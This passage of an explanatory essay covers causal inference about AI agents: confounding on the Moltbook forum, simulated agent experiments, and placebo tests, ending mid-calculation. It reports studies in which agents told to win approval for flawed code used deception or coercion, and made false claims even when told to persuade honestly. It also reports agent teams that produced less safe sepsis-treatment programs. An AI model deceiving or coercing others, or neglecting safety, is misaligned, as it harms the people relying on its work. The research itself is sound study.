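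A small example shows why. Let x be the number of posts about cryptocurrency that an agent's prompt asks for each day, y the number it writes, and x̄ and ȳ the averages of these over its forum. In one causal model, each agent adds one post for every two that the average agent writes:

y = x + ½ȳ

Averaging both sides over the forum gives ȳ = x̄ + ½ȳ, so ȳ = 2x̄ and y = x + x̄. In a rival model, agents ignore one another, but the forum's rules are suited to its members and require x̄ extra posts from everyone. This model also gives y = x + x̄.

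If x̄ is 3, an agent whose prompt asks for 4 posts writes 7 under either model. The models differ only under interventions. If a moderator hid everyone else's posts from this agent, it would write 4 posts under the first model but still 7 under the second.

### Agents that were alike before they met

Manski considered influence from a group average. Shalizi and Thomas prove that a record of who interacts with whom does not in general solve the problem, because of homophily, the tendency of similar units to form links.

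Let Y_j(t−1) be agent j's earlier behaviour, Y_i(t) agent i's later behaviour, X_i and X_j their unrecorded traits, and A_ij the link between them. If traits affect both links and behaviour, the causal graph contains this path:

Y_j(t−1) ← X_j → A_ij ← X_i → Y_i(t)

The link is a collider on this path, so an analyst who studies linked pairs adjusts for it and opens the path. The behaviour of linked agents then correlates even if neither affects the other. Adjusting for each agent's earlier behaviour does not close the path, and neither does assuming that every relationship between variables is linear.

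Suppose every agent has one partner with the same operator, the person who set up both. Half the operators care about some topic, and each of their agents posts on it with probability 0.8 on any day. For the other operators' agents the probability is 0.1. Once the operator is known, every post is an independent draw, so no agent influences another. Even so, an agent posts with probability 0.72 if its partner posted the day before, and 0.23 if it did not:

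(½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.1²) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.325 / 0.45 ≈ 0.72

(½ × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.9) = 0.125 / 0.55 ≈ 0.23

A post by the partner raises the probability that the operator cares about the topic from 50% to 89%. The next table shows the results of comparing more similar agents.

| Agents compared | Chance of posting if the partner posted the day before | If the partner did not |
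|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 23% |
| Those that also posted the day before | 79% | 55% |
| Those that did not post the day before | 55% | 13% |
| Those whose operator cares about the topic | 80% | 80% |
| Those whose operator does not | 10% | 10% |

Adjusting for an agent's earlier behaviour leaves gaps of 24 and 42 points, because that behaviour only roughly indicates who the operator is. Adjusting for the operator removes the gap. This agrees with Shalizi and Thomas's conclusion that the analyst has to observe either the traits that drive behaviour or the traits that drive links.

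They also describe how to measure the bias using a third party that is just as similar but cannot have had any influence. Here that could be another agent with the same operator whose posts the first agent never sees. Its posts would predict the first agent's equally well, 72% against 23%, which would show that the partner's actual influence is zero.

Linked units may also share an environment. In a human network, for example, a new fast-food restaurant might make a group of friends gain weight. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes shared environments and homophily as nearly ubiquitous sources of confounding in social networks.

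### What Moltbook's agents have in common

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Agents post in topical communities called submolts. In simulated populations, researchers can randomise what agents see, but studies of Moltbook mostly rely on its public records.

Agents on Moltbook share far more than human acquaintances do. Many run on the same few language models, so they may react alike to the same news without having read each other's posts. Many also share an operator. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, an average of 88 each.

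Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li thinks it more likely that one operator's script ran through the accounts in turn than that one account's comment prompted the next. A researcher studying contagion might infer influence between the accounts from the same data.

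Agents also take instructions from the platform. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents regularly download a checklist from Moltbook's server and carry it out. The platform's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their "human" with, and Li found "my human" or a similar phrase in 17.2% of early posts. The phrase could look like slang that had spread from agent to agent.

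Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the files to study six changes in these instructions. After a limit on new agents took effect on 8 February, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After a redesign around 1 March, which told agents not to post just because time had passed, posts per day fell by 48%.

These before-and-after comparisons have no control group. Cryptocurrency posts in the main submolt fell by 83% after a ban on 14 February, but a huge burst of token-trading posts had appeared on 9 February, so some of the fall may have happened anyway. The evidence from the limit on new agents is more convincing because the limit restricted comments much more than posts, and only comments fell sharply. Any such change affects thousands of agents at once, and an analyst could mistake their simultaneous response for a behaviour spreading among them.

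### Three studies of influence

Three studies of influence between agents measured different things and reached different conclusions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents through the platform's first month and concluded that conflict is contagious. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, June 2026) found that replies mostly neutralise negative sentiment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no sign that agents influence one another's later posts.

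| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Share of later comments that are hostile to another agent | Threads with and without early conflict | 13.7% against 3.6% after a post; 25.9% against 11.1% after a first comment |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | Share of replies with negative wording | Replies to negative and neutral texts | 29.7% against 17.4% |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Change in an agent's similarity to a post after commenting on it | A random post from the same day | Both centred near zero |

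The first two results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In both, the share of negative or hostile responses was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher after a negative or hostile text. Feng and colleagues compared this with threads that had no early conflict and called the difference contagion. Ben chaabane and colleagues asked whether most replies to negative texts were negative. Because only 29.7% were, they concluded that negativity doesn't mainly reproduce itself. But influence can exist without producing a majority, so the 29.7% should be compared with the 17.4% for neutral texts, or with the 19.6% they found after shuffling the replies at random.

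Neither comparison isolates influence. A post about a scam may attract angry comments because of the scam, and one operator's agents may write both the post and the replies. Shuffling breaks the link between a reply and its topic along with any influence, so it can't separate the two. Ben Chaabane and colleagues acknowledge that reply links do not show causation. When they removed the most active tenth of agents, the figure fell from 29.7% to 23.5%, so a small group of accounts may have produced much of the association.

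They also found that the average sentiment of posts correlated about as strongly with that of the next day's comments (0.54) as with that of the same day's comments (0.55). They take this as evidence against delayed spread, but a slow change in the platform's topics could produce both correlations, whether or not agents influence one another.

Li, Li and Zhou's design deals better with stable differences between agents. For instance, they measured how similar an agent's posts were to another agent's post, using the 20 it wrote before commenting on that post and the 20 it wrote afterwards. Because they compared each agent with itself, an operator or prompt that stayed the same could not explain a change in similarity. The random post from the same day controlled for platform-wide changes in topic.

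A result of zero here does not rule out influence. An agent may comment on a post at a moment when its interests happen to be close to the post's topic, and then return to its usual topics. That return would lower the similarity and could cancel out a real shift towards the post. The test also requires many posts from each agent, whereas the average agent in MoltNet wrote seven.

Whether a study finds influence also depends on which outcome it measures. A language model responds to whatever is in its prompt, so a hostile comment could easily provoke a hostile reply without affecting the agent's next 20 posts. Conflict could therefore spread within threads even if agents' own posts do not become more like the posts they comment on. Whether a comment has a lasting effect depends partly on the agent's memory, and researchers disagree about how much memory Moltbook agents have. Li, Li and Zhou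 list agent-level memory as a feature of the platform, while Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, say that its agents do not appear to have explicit long-term memory of their experiences.

### Do agents respond to upvotes?

Studies also disagree about rewards. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts with its displayed profile. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity fell from 0.345 before the agent's most popular post to 0.256 afterwards. They attribute this drop to the reward.

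But they have no comparison group, and their data show that agents drift away from their profiles anyway. On 9 February, 96% of posts in their data were standardised token-trading messages, which would rarely match anyone's profile. An agent whose most popular post came before that day could appear to have changed because of its success.

They also report that popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. If an agent's most upvoted post tends to come early, most of its posts will come later even if it ignores votes. Early posts may have had less competition. In *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), the first quarter of accounts to arrive received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. Price and colleagues suggest explanations including weaker competition, more capable operators and more time to collect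 votes.

Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups (of ten, for example) and checked whether each group moved towards the most popular posts in the previous group and away from the least popular. They then shuffled the votes within each group and repeated the calculation. Shuffling keeps any general drift over time, so the comparison isolates the association with votes. The real and shuffled results almost completely overlapped.

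This is a better test than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it may lack statistical power. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so the most and least popular posts in a group of ten often differ by very few upvotes.

### Communities that grow alike

A community can become more uniform even if none of its members changes. Li, Han and colleagues studied 377,018 posts in 42 submolts over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more similar to one another in 12 submolts and significantly less similar in 8. Among agents active in at least 10 of the weeks, none of those 12 submolts showed significant convergence. They conclude that the convergence came from sorting, as agents that fit in joined and others left.

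Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the submolt they chose and 0.34 to a random other one, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. Agents that fitted in stayed a little longer than those that didn't, 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40.

The evidence about newcomers is ambiguous because an agent may read a submolt before first posting there. High similarity could mean that the agent chose a community that suited it or that it adapted its first post to the community. Li, Han and colleagues show that agents' public profiles explain only 5.6% of the variation in this similarity. However, they did not have the agents' system prompts, which may contain much more about the agents' interests. An agent that adapted immediately would also produce a first post that its profile did not predict.

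The result for long-staying agents is stronger evidence against gradual adaptation. It can't rule out adaptation within an agent's first few posts, and agents that stay for ten weeks may be unusually stable.

### Signs of a human behind the agent

Resemblance between agents could reflect human behaviour if people wrote or prompted many of their posts. In early 2026, posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion or denounced humanity attracted worldwide attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* argues that people were behind most of these posts.

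Its main evidence is timing. Agents on OpenClaw, the software that most of them are supposed to use, wake up on a schedule, which at first meant checking Moltbook every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Agents with a CoV below 0.5 counted as autonomous, and those with a CoV above 1 counted as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between.

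An agent that checks in on a regular schedule may still post irregularly, because it can decide to post nothing. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of earlier checks, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p), so it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

The schedule also changed, from a check every four hours to one every half hour. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the change to 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen-day period. An agent that posted at every check for equal lengths of time before and after the change would have a CoV of about 1.2 and count as human-influenced, even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

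Automated accounts can be irregular for other reasons. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of their study. They classified 99 as irregular, using their own threshold of 0.7 for posts and comments. Many agents acted in bursts, with less than a minute between actions. Zerhoudi and colleagues took these bursts as a sign of scripts, whereas Li took irregular posting as a sign of people.

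### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li tested the timing measure using an unplanned outage. After Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, the platform went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. It cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents influenced by people returned first, and that the measure therefore works.

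The outage itself may have made returning accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one gap of 48 hours around the shutdown. With n regular gaps, its CoV is

11√n / (n + 12)

With 22 regular gaps, the CoV is 1.5. If the agent posted every four hours for the rest of the fourteen days, it would have 72 regular gaps and a CoV of 1.1, so it would still count as human-influenced. It would need about eleven weeks of regular posts to count as autonomous. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

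Accounts that first posted after the restart have no such gap. If old accounts made up a larger share of the first six hours than of the data as a whole, irregular accounts would too, even if no human wrote anything. Li's results for shorter windows fit this explanation. Only 9.2% of agents looked autonomous between 30 January and 2 February, a window that includes part of the outage, compared with 47.9% between 3 and 6 February and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February. Shorter windows also leave less time for other interruptions, so these figures don't prove it. A better test would calculate each agent's regularity from its posts before the shutdown and then compare how quickly regular and irregular agents returned.

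Several details of the shutdown are also unclear:

- The overall figure of 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li gives elsewhere. Measured against 54.8%, the excess among early returners shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.
- Li's detailed dates, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, which the introduction mentions, would fit 44 hours.
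- Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the platform was supposedly offline, and Li's own data contain comments from that day.
- One passage says that human-influenced agents returned first. Another says that autonomous agents resumed before people did, and presents this too as support for the measure. If either order counts as support, the shutdown can't test the measure.

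Every owner had to log their agent in again, so the speed of an agent's return mainly reflects how attentive its owner was. Even a clean result would therefore not show whether a human wrote the posts. An owner who logs an agent in within six hours may then leave it to write every post by itself, while another may return after three days and dictate each one.

### Signals that did not agree

Li compared timing with two other possible signs of human involvement. One was content, such as advertising or phrases suggesting that the agent was completing an assigned task. The other was the owner's X account, such as whether it had any followers. Each had an association of 0.04 with the timing measure, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and both associations could easily be due to chance.

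The paper first says that these signals should correlate with human influence, then concludes from the lack of correlation that they capture different aspects of it. They may, since a person could schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But the correlation would also be absent if timing, or both of the other signals, had little to do with human involvement. In one group, 118 posts with identical promotional text all came from accounts with very irregular timing, a pattern that a script could produce as easily as a person.

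Li traced six viral phenomena to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the originating accounts had a timing classification. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so this finding is also inconclusive.

Li also treats a sharp fall in posts on a topic after the shutdown as evidence that people had been promoting it. Posts hostile to humanity became seven times less common. But "my human" posts, which Li attributes to the platform's own suggestions, also became almost four times less common.

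People could have interfered, because the open database let anyone post as any agent, but the study has no posts whose origin is known. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents a person is prompting. Running the prompted agents on the same schedule as their unprompted counterparts would show how often the timing measure correctly distinguishes them.

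## Using simulated populations of agents

In a simulation, researchers can rerun a month of interaction between agents with half of the replies hidden, which nobody can do for Moltbook's first month. They can randomly assign which agents read one another's messages and repeat the process as often as their budget allows. The main concern is then whether the simulation resembles the system it is meant to represent, rather than confounding.

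That doubt is more serious when simulated agents stand in for people than when they represent deployed AI agents. To study deployed agents, researchers can use the same language models in the simulation, so only the tasks, tools and other agents may be unrealistic. If language models stand in for people, researchers also have to assume that the models respond as people would.

### One agent disagreeing with another

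In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single dissenting message moves an agent. Seven open-weight models labelled short texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal. Each model labelled each text ten times on its own and gave a reason each time. One model, the judge, then saw its earlier answer next to a peer's opposing answer and reason, and labelled the text again, also ten times.

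The influence score is the rise in the probability that the judge gives the peer's label. If a judge called a text literal in all ten solo attempts and sarcastic in eight of ten after reading the peer, the score for that text is 0.8.

Most average scores were above 0.5. Gemma 27B was the easiest to sway, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89 across the three tasks. Yet on its own, it had given the same label all ten times for about 98% of the texts in each task. A model's consistency on its own is therefore a poor guide to how easily peers will sway it. Scores varied about twice as much between judges as between peers, so the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of peer.

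Small changes to the prompt could matter just as much. On the sarcasm task, Llama 70B moved Qwen 72B by only 0.13, but the effect rose to 0.76 when the researchers removed Qwen's earlier answer from its prompt. Qwen's susceptibility thus depends on whether the surrounding software includes that answer in the prompt.

The design has two weaknesses, even though the researchers controlled who talked to whom. Asking the judge to reconsider in the second round might change some answers even without dissent. Judges almost never switched when the peer agreed with them, but the agreement may have made them less likely to switch. A second attempt after a neutral message would be a cleaner baseline.

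The researchers also could not assign disagreement between agents. Two copies of one model can disagree only about texts that the model labels inconsistently, whereas two different models can also disagree about texts that each labels consistently. Other models influenced gpt-oss-20b 17% to 79% less than its own copies did, depending on the task, but part of that gap may come from differences in the texts they disagreed about.

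### Being told to influence and trying to

In that experiment, the peer only gave its opinion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to get their way. In three of its five settings, agent A submits something that agent B should reject under written rules, such as code with a security flaw. Without further instructions, A gets approval about 8% of the time. In the treated runs, A receives instructions to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, A also receives tools that can, for example, put a named person's reputation at risk.

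The table gives three estimates of the change in B's approval rate, in percentage points, pooled over these three settings.

| Type of influence | Effect of giving A the instruction | Difference in runs where A made a valid attempt | Effect of an attempt, estimated from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 | 9.5 |

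The researchers set the instruction themselves, so comparing all runs with and without it gives its causal effect. That effect includes refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs, which lowers the average.

The middle column leaves out refusals and other runs that broke the rules of the test. This selects runs by something that happened after the assignment, which can bias the estimate of coercion's effect. Suppose threats have no effect. In half the runs B wavers and approves 40% of the time, and in the other half it never approves. If A threatens B only when B wavers, the approval rate is 40% in runs with threats and 20% in runs without the instruction, so threats appear to add 20 points. In the actual data, the filter kept 20% of the coercion runs and 91% of the baseline runs.

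The last column avoids this selection by using the instruction as an instrumental variable. It divides the instruction's effect on approval by its effect on the share of runs with an attempt. For coercion, on the full set of runs, that is roughly 5.9 / 0.62 = 9.5 points. The calculation assumes that the instruction affects approval only by causing an attempt.

Smith and colleagues show that this assumption does not fully hold. Baseline runs ended at B's first decision, but treated runs continued after a rejection, so the instruction also gave B more chances to approve. Even without any threat, treated runs had an approval rate 6 points above the baseline. Adjusting for this difference lowers the estimate for coercion to about 6 points and for deception to about 36. The extra turns also contribute to the effect of the instruction itself, and separating out their contribution would require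 a baseline of equal length.

The labels in the table describe A's instructions, which A did not always follow. A made at least one false claim in 57% of the persuasion runs, although it was instructed not to. The 18.9 points are therefore the effect of telling an agent to persuade, and honest argument alone might have a smaller effect.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of outcome. In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time. Persuasion raised agent A's chance of getting its preferred slot from 2.7% to 36.3%, but 34.9% of the negotiations then ended without a meeting, so on average A gained almost nothing.

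### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Researchers can also change how a whole team is organised. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers each responsible for one part, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, since even a perfect one that met the first would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which target to sacrifice.

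Teams' programs missed more patients than single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

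The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They assigned set-ups at random, so differences in results between the set-ups are causal effects. On the sepsis task, neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety closed the gap. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked for most models. The most reliable set-up combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager stated the safety requirements.

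The contrast between making everyone responsible and making one agent responsible is good evidence for the explanation, although the instructions also differed in other ways.

Srinivasan and colleagues also used transcripts of the runs to look for the mechanism. A language model read them and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients or tried to fix it. The researchers then checked how much of each set-up's advantage over the plain team remained after adjusting for these three behaviours.

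| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The paper acknowledges that nobody assigned the behaviours, so the associations in the table may not be causal. A run in which the agents happen to give more weight to patients' interests may contain more repairs and also produce a safer program for other reasons. If the associations were causal, they would mean that a single agent does better mostly because it tests and repairs its work, while the document works in some other way, perhaps by making the agents more cautious.

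The quality of the program also affects the behaviours. Runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 18 points lower than otherwise similar runs, presumably because a good program leaves little harm to discover. The language model that labelled the transcripts was also given each run's final score. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the score may still have influenced which behaviours it labelled.

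On the recommender task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. A direct test would assign one of the behaviours to half of the runs, for example by automatically running the finished program and showing the agents the result.

### Counting agents that have talked to each other

A simulation can produce thousands of agents with little effort, which makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Suppose a researcher runs 10 sessions with 20 agents each. If the agents within a session influence one another, their outcomes are correlated, and the 200 agents provide less information than 200 independent observations would.

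The design effect measures the loss. With m agents per session and a correlation of ρ between agents in the same session, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent agents by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 agents per session and a correlation of 0.3 between agents in the same session, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be if the agents were independent. The 200 agents therefore carry as much information as about 200 / 6.7 ≈ 30 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 2.6 times as wide as one calculated by assuming independence. Adding agents to the same ten sessions hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33. Running ten more sessions of 20 agents doubles the equivalent number from about 30 to about 60.

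In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether interaction changes copies of a model. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a short private briefing about how to divide a budget. In some runs the copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they did not talk. Each copy took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the run.

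The researchers treated each run as one observation. In the first of two scenarios, the total shift in answers across five personality traits averaged 1.68 points in the eight runs with conversation and 0.76 in the five without, a difference of 0.92. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/1,287 ≈ 0.0008. The difference in the second scenario was almost the same, at 0.91 points.

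Talking to others may not be the main cause of the shift. When each agent instead wrote down its thoughts privately, with as many model calls as in the conversations, about three-quarters of the shift still occurred. The difference between conversation and private writing could be due to chance in both scenarios (p = 0.14 and 0.39).

A shift in the average answer is also different from a correlation between agents, because agents that all change independently can still count as separate observations. Zheng and colleagues measured low correlations of −0.08 and 0.03 in the runs with conversation. The highest, 0.13, came from runs in which the agents never talked, and it would reduce 40 agents to the equivalent of 21 independent ones. The loss in the example with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore much more severe than any in this experiment. Treating the run as the unit is still safer, because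 a handful of runs is too few to show that the correlation is negligible, and it may be higher for outcomes that the agents discuss.

### Language models in place of people

Companies and social scientists use language models to predict how people would respond to a price, a message or a new product. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows that randomising the treatment in such a simulation does not prevent confounding.

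The current version of the paper uses 40 supermarket products and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. GPT-4o mini was asked 50 times per price whether a customer would buy the product, and about 1,000 Americans were asked the same questions. As the price rose, purchases fell among the people but first rose and then fell in the simulation.

The simulated shopper and shop can vary with the price because the model generates them from a prompt that already contains it. In a real experiment, both exist before the researcher randomly chooses the price. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to give a higher past price, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date.

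*From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 paper on language models in psychology, illustrates the problem with the example of a product priced at $8 instead of $5. In a hypothetical market, 60% of customers buy the product at $5 when a rival product also costs $5. At $8, only 20% would buy it if the rival still cost $5, but 55% would if the rival cost $8 too. If a model simulates customers as though both prices had risen, the simulated purchase rate will fall by 5 percentage points, although raising only the first product's price would reduce the rate by 40 points.

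The simulation weights the unstated details by how likely they are at each price, as a raw average of logged outcomes does. The adjustment formula would instead use the same weights at every price. The model's assumption is reasonable for prediction, because rival prices tend to move together. It is wrong only for estimating what happens when one price changes and nothing else does.

One remedy is to specify more details. Describing the customers' demographics improved the results but did not remove the problem. Stating the rival's price creates a different problem, because it draws the simulated customer's attention to something many real shoppers never check.

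Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. If the prompt explains that the price varies by design, the model has no reason to infer anything about the rest of the shop from the price. This improved the predictions of every model they tested, but they cautioned in their first version (2023) that the result applies only to that experimental design. *From Prompts to Constructs* adds that mentioning an experiment may change the psychological process that the researcher wants to simulate.

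Other papers have built on the finding. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) found the same rise and fall with the larger GPT-4o, and treats telling the model about the experiment as one way of making the situation explicit. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) instead analyses simulated experiments as observational studies. It asks the simulated users about their income, religion and other traits and adjusts for the answers, though the adjustment covers only the traits it asks about. In one application, it tests AI agents by having simulated users ask differently prompted versions of an agent to recommend a book or film.

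*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) starts from a structural causal model. Its system proposes possible causes of an outcome, creates agents with different values of each cause, lets them interact and estimates the size of each effect. For example, in a negotiation over a mug, it varies the buyer's budget and the seller's attachment to the mug. The causal model makes the intended interventions explicit, but the language model may still simulate a different kind of buyer when the budget is large.

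Agreement with past human experiments is only partly reassuring. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison with 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large. Such predictions may help a researcher choose which message to test, but not estimate how large its effect will be. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) criticises researchers for assuming that a model that reproduces some human results will be right about others in the same field.

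### Accounts that may be human or AI

On many platforms, people and AI agents mix, and the operator can't tell which accounts are which but may still want to know how a change would affect the people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this effect without determining which accounts are human.

The analyst estimates each account's probability of being human, for example with a classifier, and forms groups with different average probabilities. Suppose a new feature raises human activity by 0.5 actions per round and lowers AI activity by 0.4. In a group that is 80% human, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32. In a group that is 20% human, it is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.22. The effect therefore rises by 0.54 as the human share rises by 60 percentage points. Extending this line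 from 80% to 100% human adds 0.18, which gives 0.5, the effect on humans.

Accounts also affect one another, so the method adds terms for the share of the platform that has the feature and for average activity in the previous round. It then predicts what humans would do if everyone had the feature and if nobody did. The analyst doesn't need to know who interacts with whom, but has to assume that:

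- the probabilities give the correct human share in each large group
- accounts do not change type
- influence is spread across many accounts, so that no single one dominates
- effects follow the linear form of the equations.

The fitted equation also uses the same influence terms for every group, so its estimates could be wrong if people and AI agents react differently to other users' activity. The paper's underlying model does allow for this difference.

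Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 200 users, half of them labelled human and half AI. The feature was a success story about a couple who had met on the site. They measured its true effects by running the same forum with the story shown to everyone and with it shown to no one. The story raised human activity by 0.505 actions per round and lowered AI activity by 0.418, so the average effect across all users was only 0.043. Standard methods gave estimates of roughly zero. With a fairly accurate classifier, the new method's estimate of the effect on humans was off by 0.037 on average.

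Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both types of user, with prompts that described the "humans" as motivated by success stories and the "AI" users as finding positive posts naive. This built in the opposite effects, so the test checks the method's arithmetic but provides no evidence about how real people respond.

The classifier scores in the test were not true probabilities either, since an account scored 0.8 by the fairly accurate classifier was almost certain to be human. This should distort the extrapolation to an all-human group, but other errors may have offset this distortion, because the most accurate classifier gave the worst final estimate of the three tested.

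The method works without knowing which accounts are human, but it still requires randomisation. In every round, the accounts that see the feature must be selected at random, and the share that see it must vary over time. An analyst couldn't apply the method to Moltbook's changes of instructions because they reached all the agents at once.

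## Testing a causal claim that no experiment backs

An analyst who has only logs can't prove that an estimate is causal, but can look for signs that it isn't. The easiest check uses only the existing data, but the most convincing one requires an experiment on a similar question.

### Looking for an effect that cannot exist

A placebo test repeats the analysis with a treatment or an outcome for which the true effect is zero. If the method still finds an effect, something other than the treatment is producing it. The study of tokenisers, for instance, would have failed such a test if it had found a jump at a rank where no vocabulary ended.

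Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, ran a placebo test on the effects of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers for 28 months. They dated each developer's adoption to the month of the first commit (a saved change to a project) that listed Claude as a co-author, and compared adopters with developers who had not yet adopted. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 (counting months without any code as zero). The increase was 1.2 languages a month later and 0.7 the month after that.

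Quispe and Xu then gave every developer a false adoption date twelve months before the real one and used only data from before the real date. The estimated effect in the false adoption month was 0.003 for the number of languages, −0.019 for languages the developer had never used before, and 0.005 for entropy, a measure of how evenly the work was spread across languages. None of these estimates was statistically significant, and neither were those for the following months. An effect of, say, 0.5 languages would have suggested that early adopters were already branching out faster than later ones. But in an ordinary comparison of the months before adoption, early adopters' running total of languages was already growing faster, so Quispe and Xu treat the result for that outcome as descriptive.

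The false dates can't rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. A developer may decide to write an app in Rust, an unfamiliar language, and install Claude Code for that reason. The new project would then explain both the adoption and the new language. A placebo test can only detect a bias that is also present in the placebo, and a date twelve months earlier usually falls before any such project began. The placebo estimate would therefore be near zero whether or not Claude Code had any effect.

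Another check removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and the number of languages still rose by 1.7. The agent's own output therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but a new project could also lead developers to write more code themselves. Quispe and Xu call their estimates associations. They suggest looking for changes in adoption that are unrelated to developers' projects, such as those that follow a price change or a regional rollout of a free version.

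A negative control is a comparison that should have the same bias as the real one but no treatment effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies the idea to prompts. Testing whether a patient's gender affects a model's advice requires changing some words, and the model may react to any change in wording. The paper therefore checks whether changing the gender has more effect than a neutral paraphrase. If the advice changes in 9% of cases when "he" becomes "she" and in 8% after a neutral paraphrase, there is little evidence that gender matters.

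A placebo or control estimate near zero is reassuring only if it is also precise. If the margin of error in the Claude Code test had been three languages either way, an estimate of 0.003 would have meant very little.

### What the data allow without assumptions

Passing a placebo test doesn't show how large the remaining bias could be. An analyst can bound that bias by dropping the assumption of no unmeasured confounding and finding every effect compatible with the data.

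Suppose a coding agent runs the project's tests on 60% of its jobs, and 70% of those jobs succeed. It skips the tests on the other 40%, and 50% of those jobs succeed. The raw difference in success rate is 0.20.

If the agent ran the tests on every job, the 60% would succeed at the rate in the logs. Nobody knows how the other 40% would do with tests, but their success rate must be between 0 and 1:

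lowest E[Y(1)] = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42

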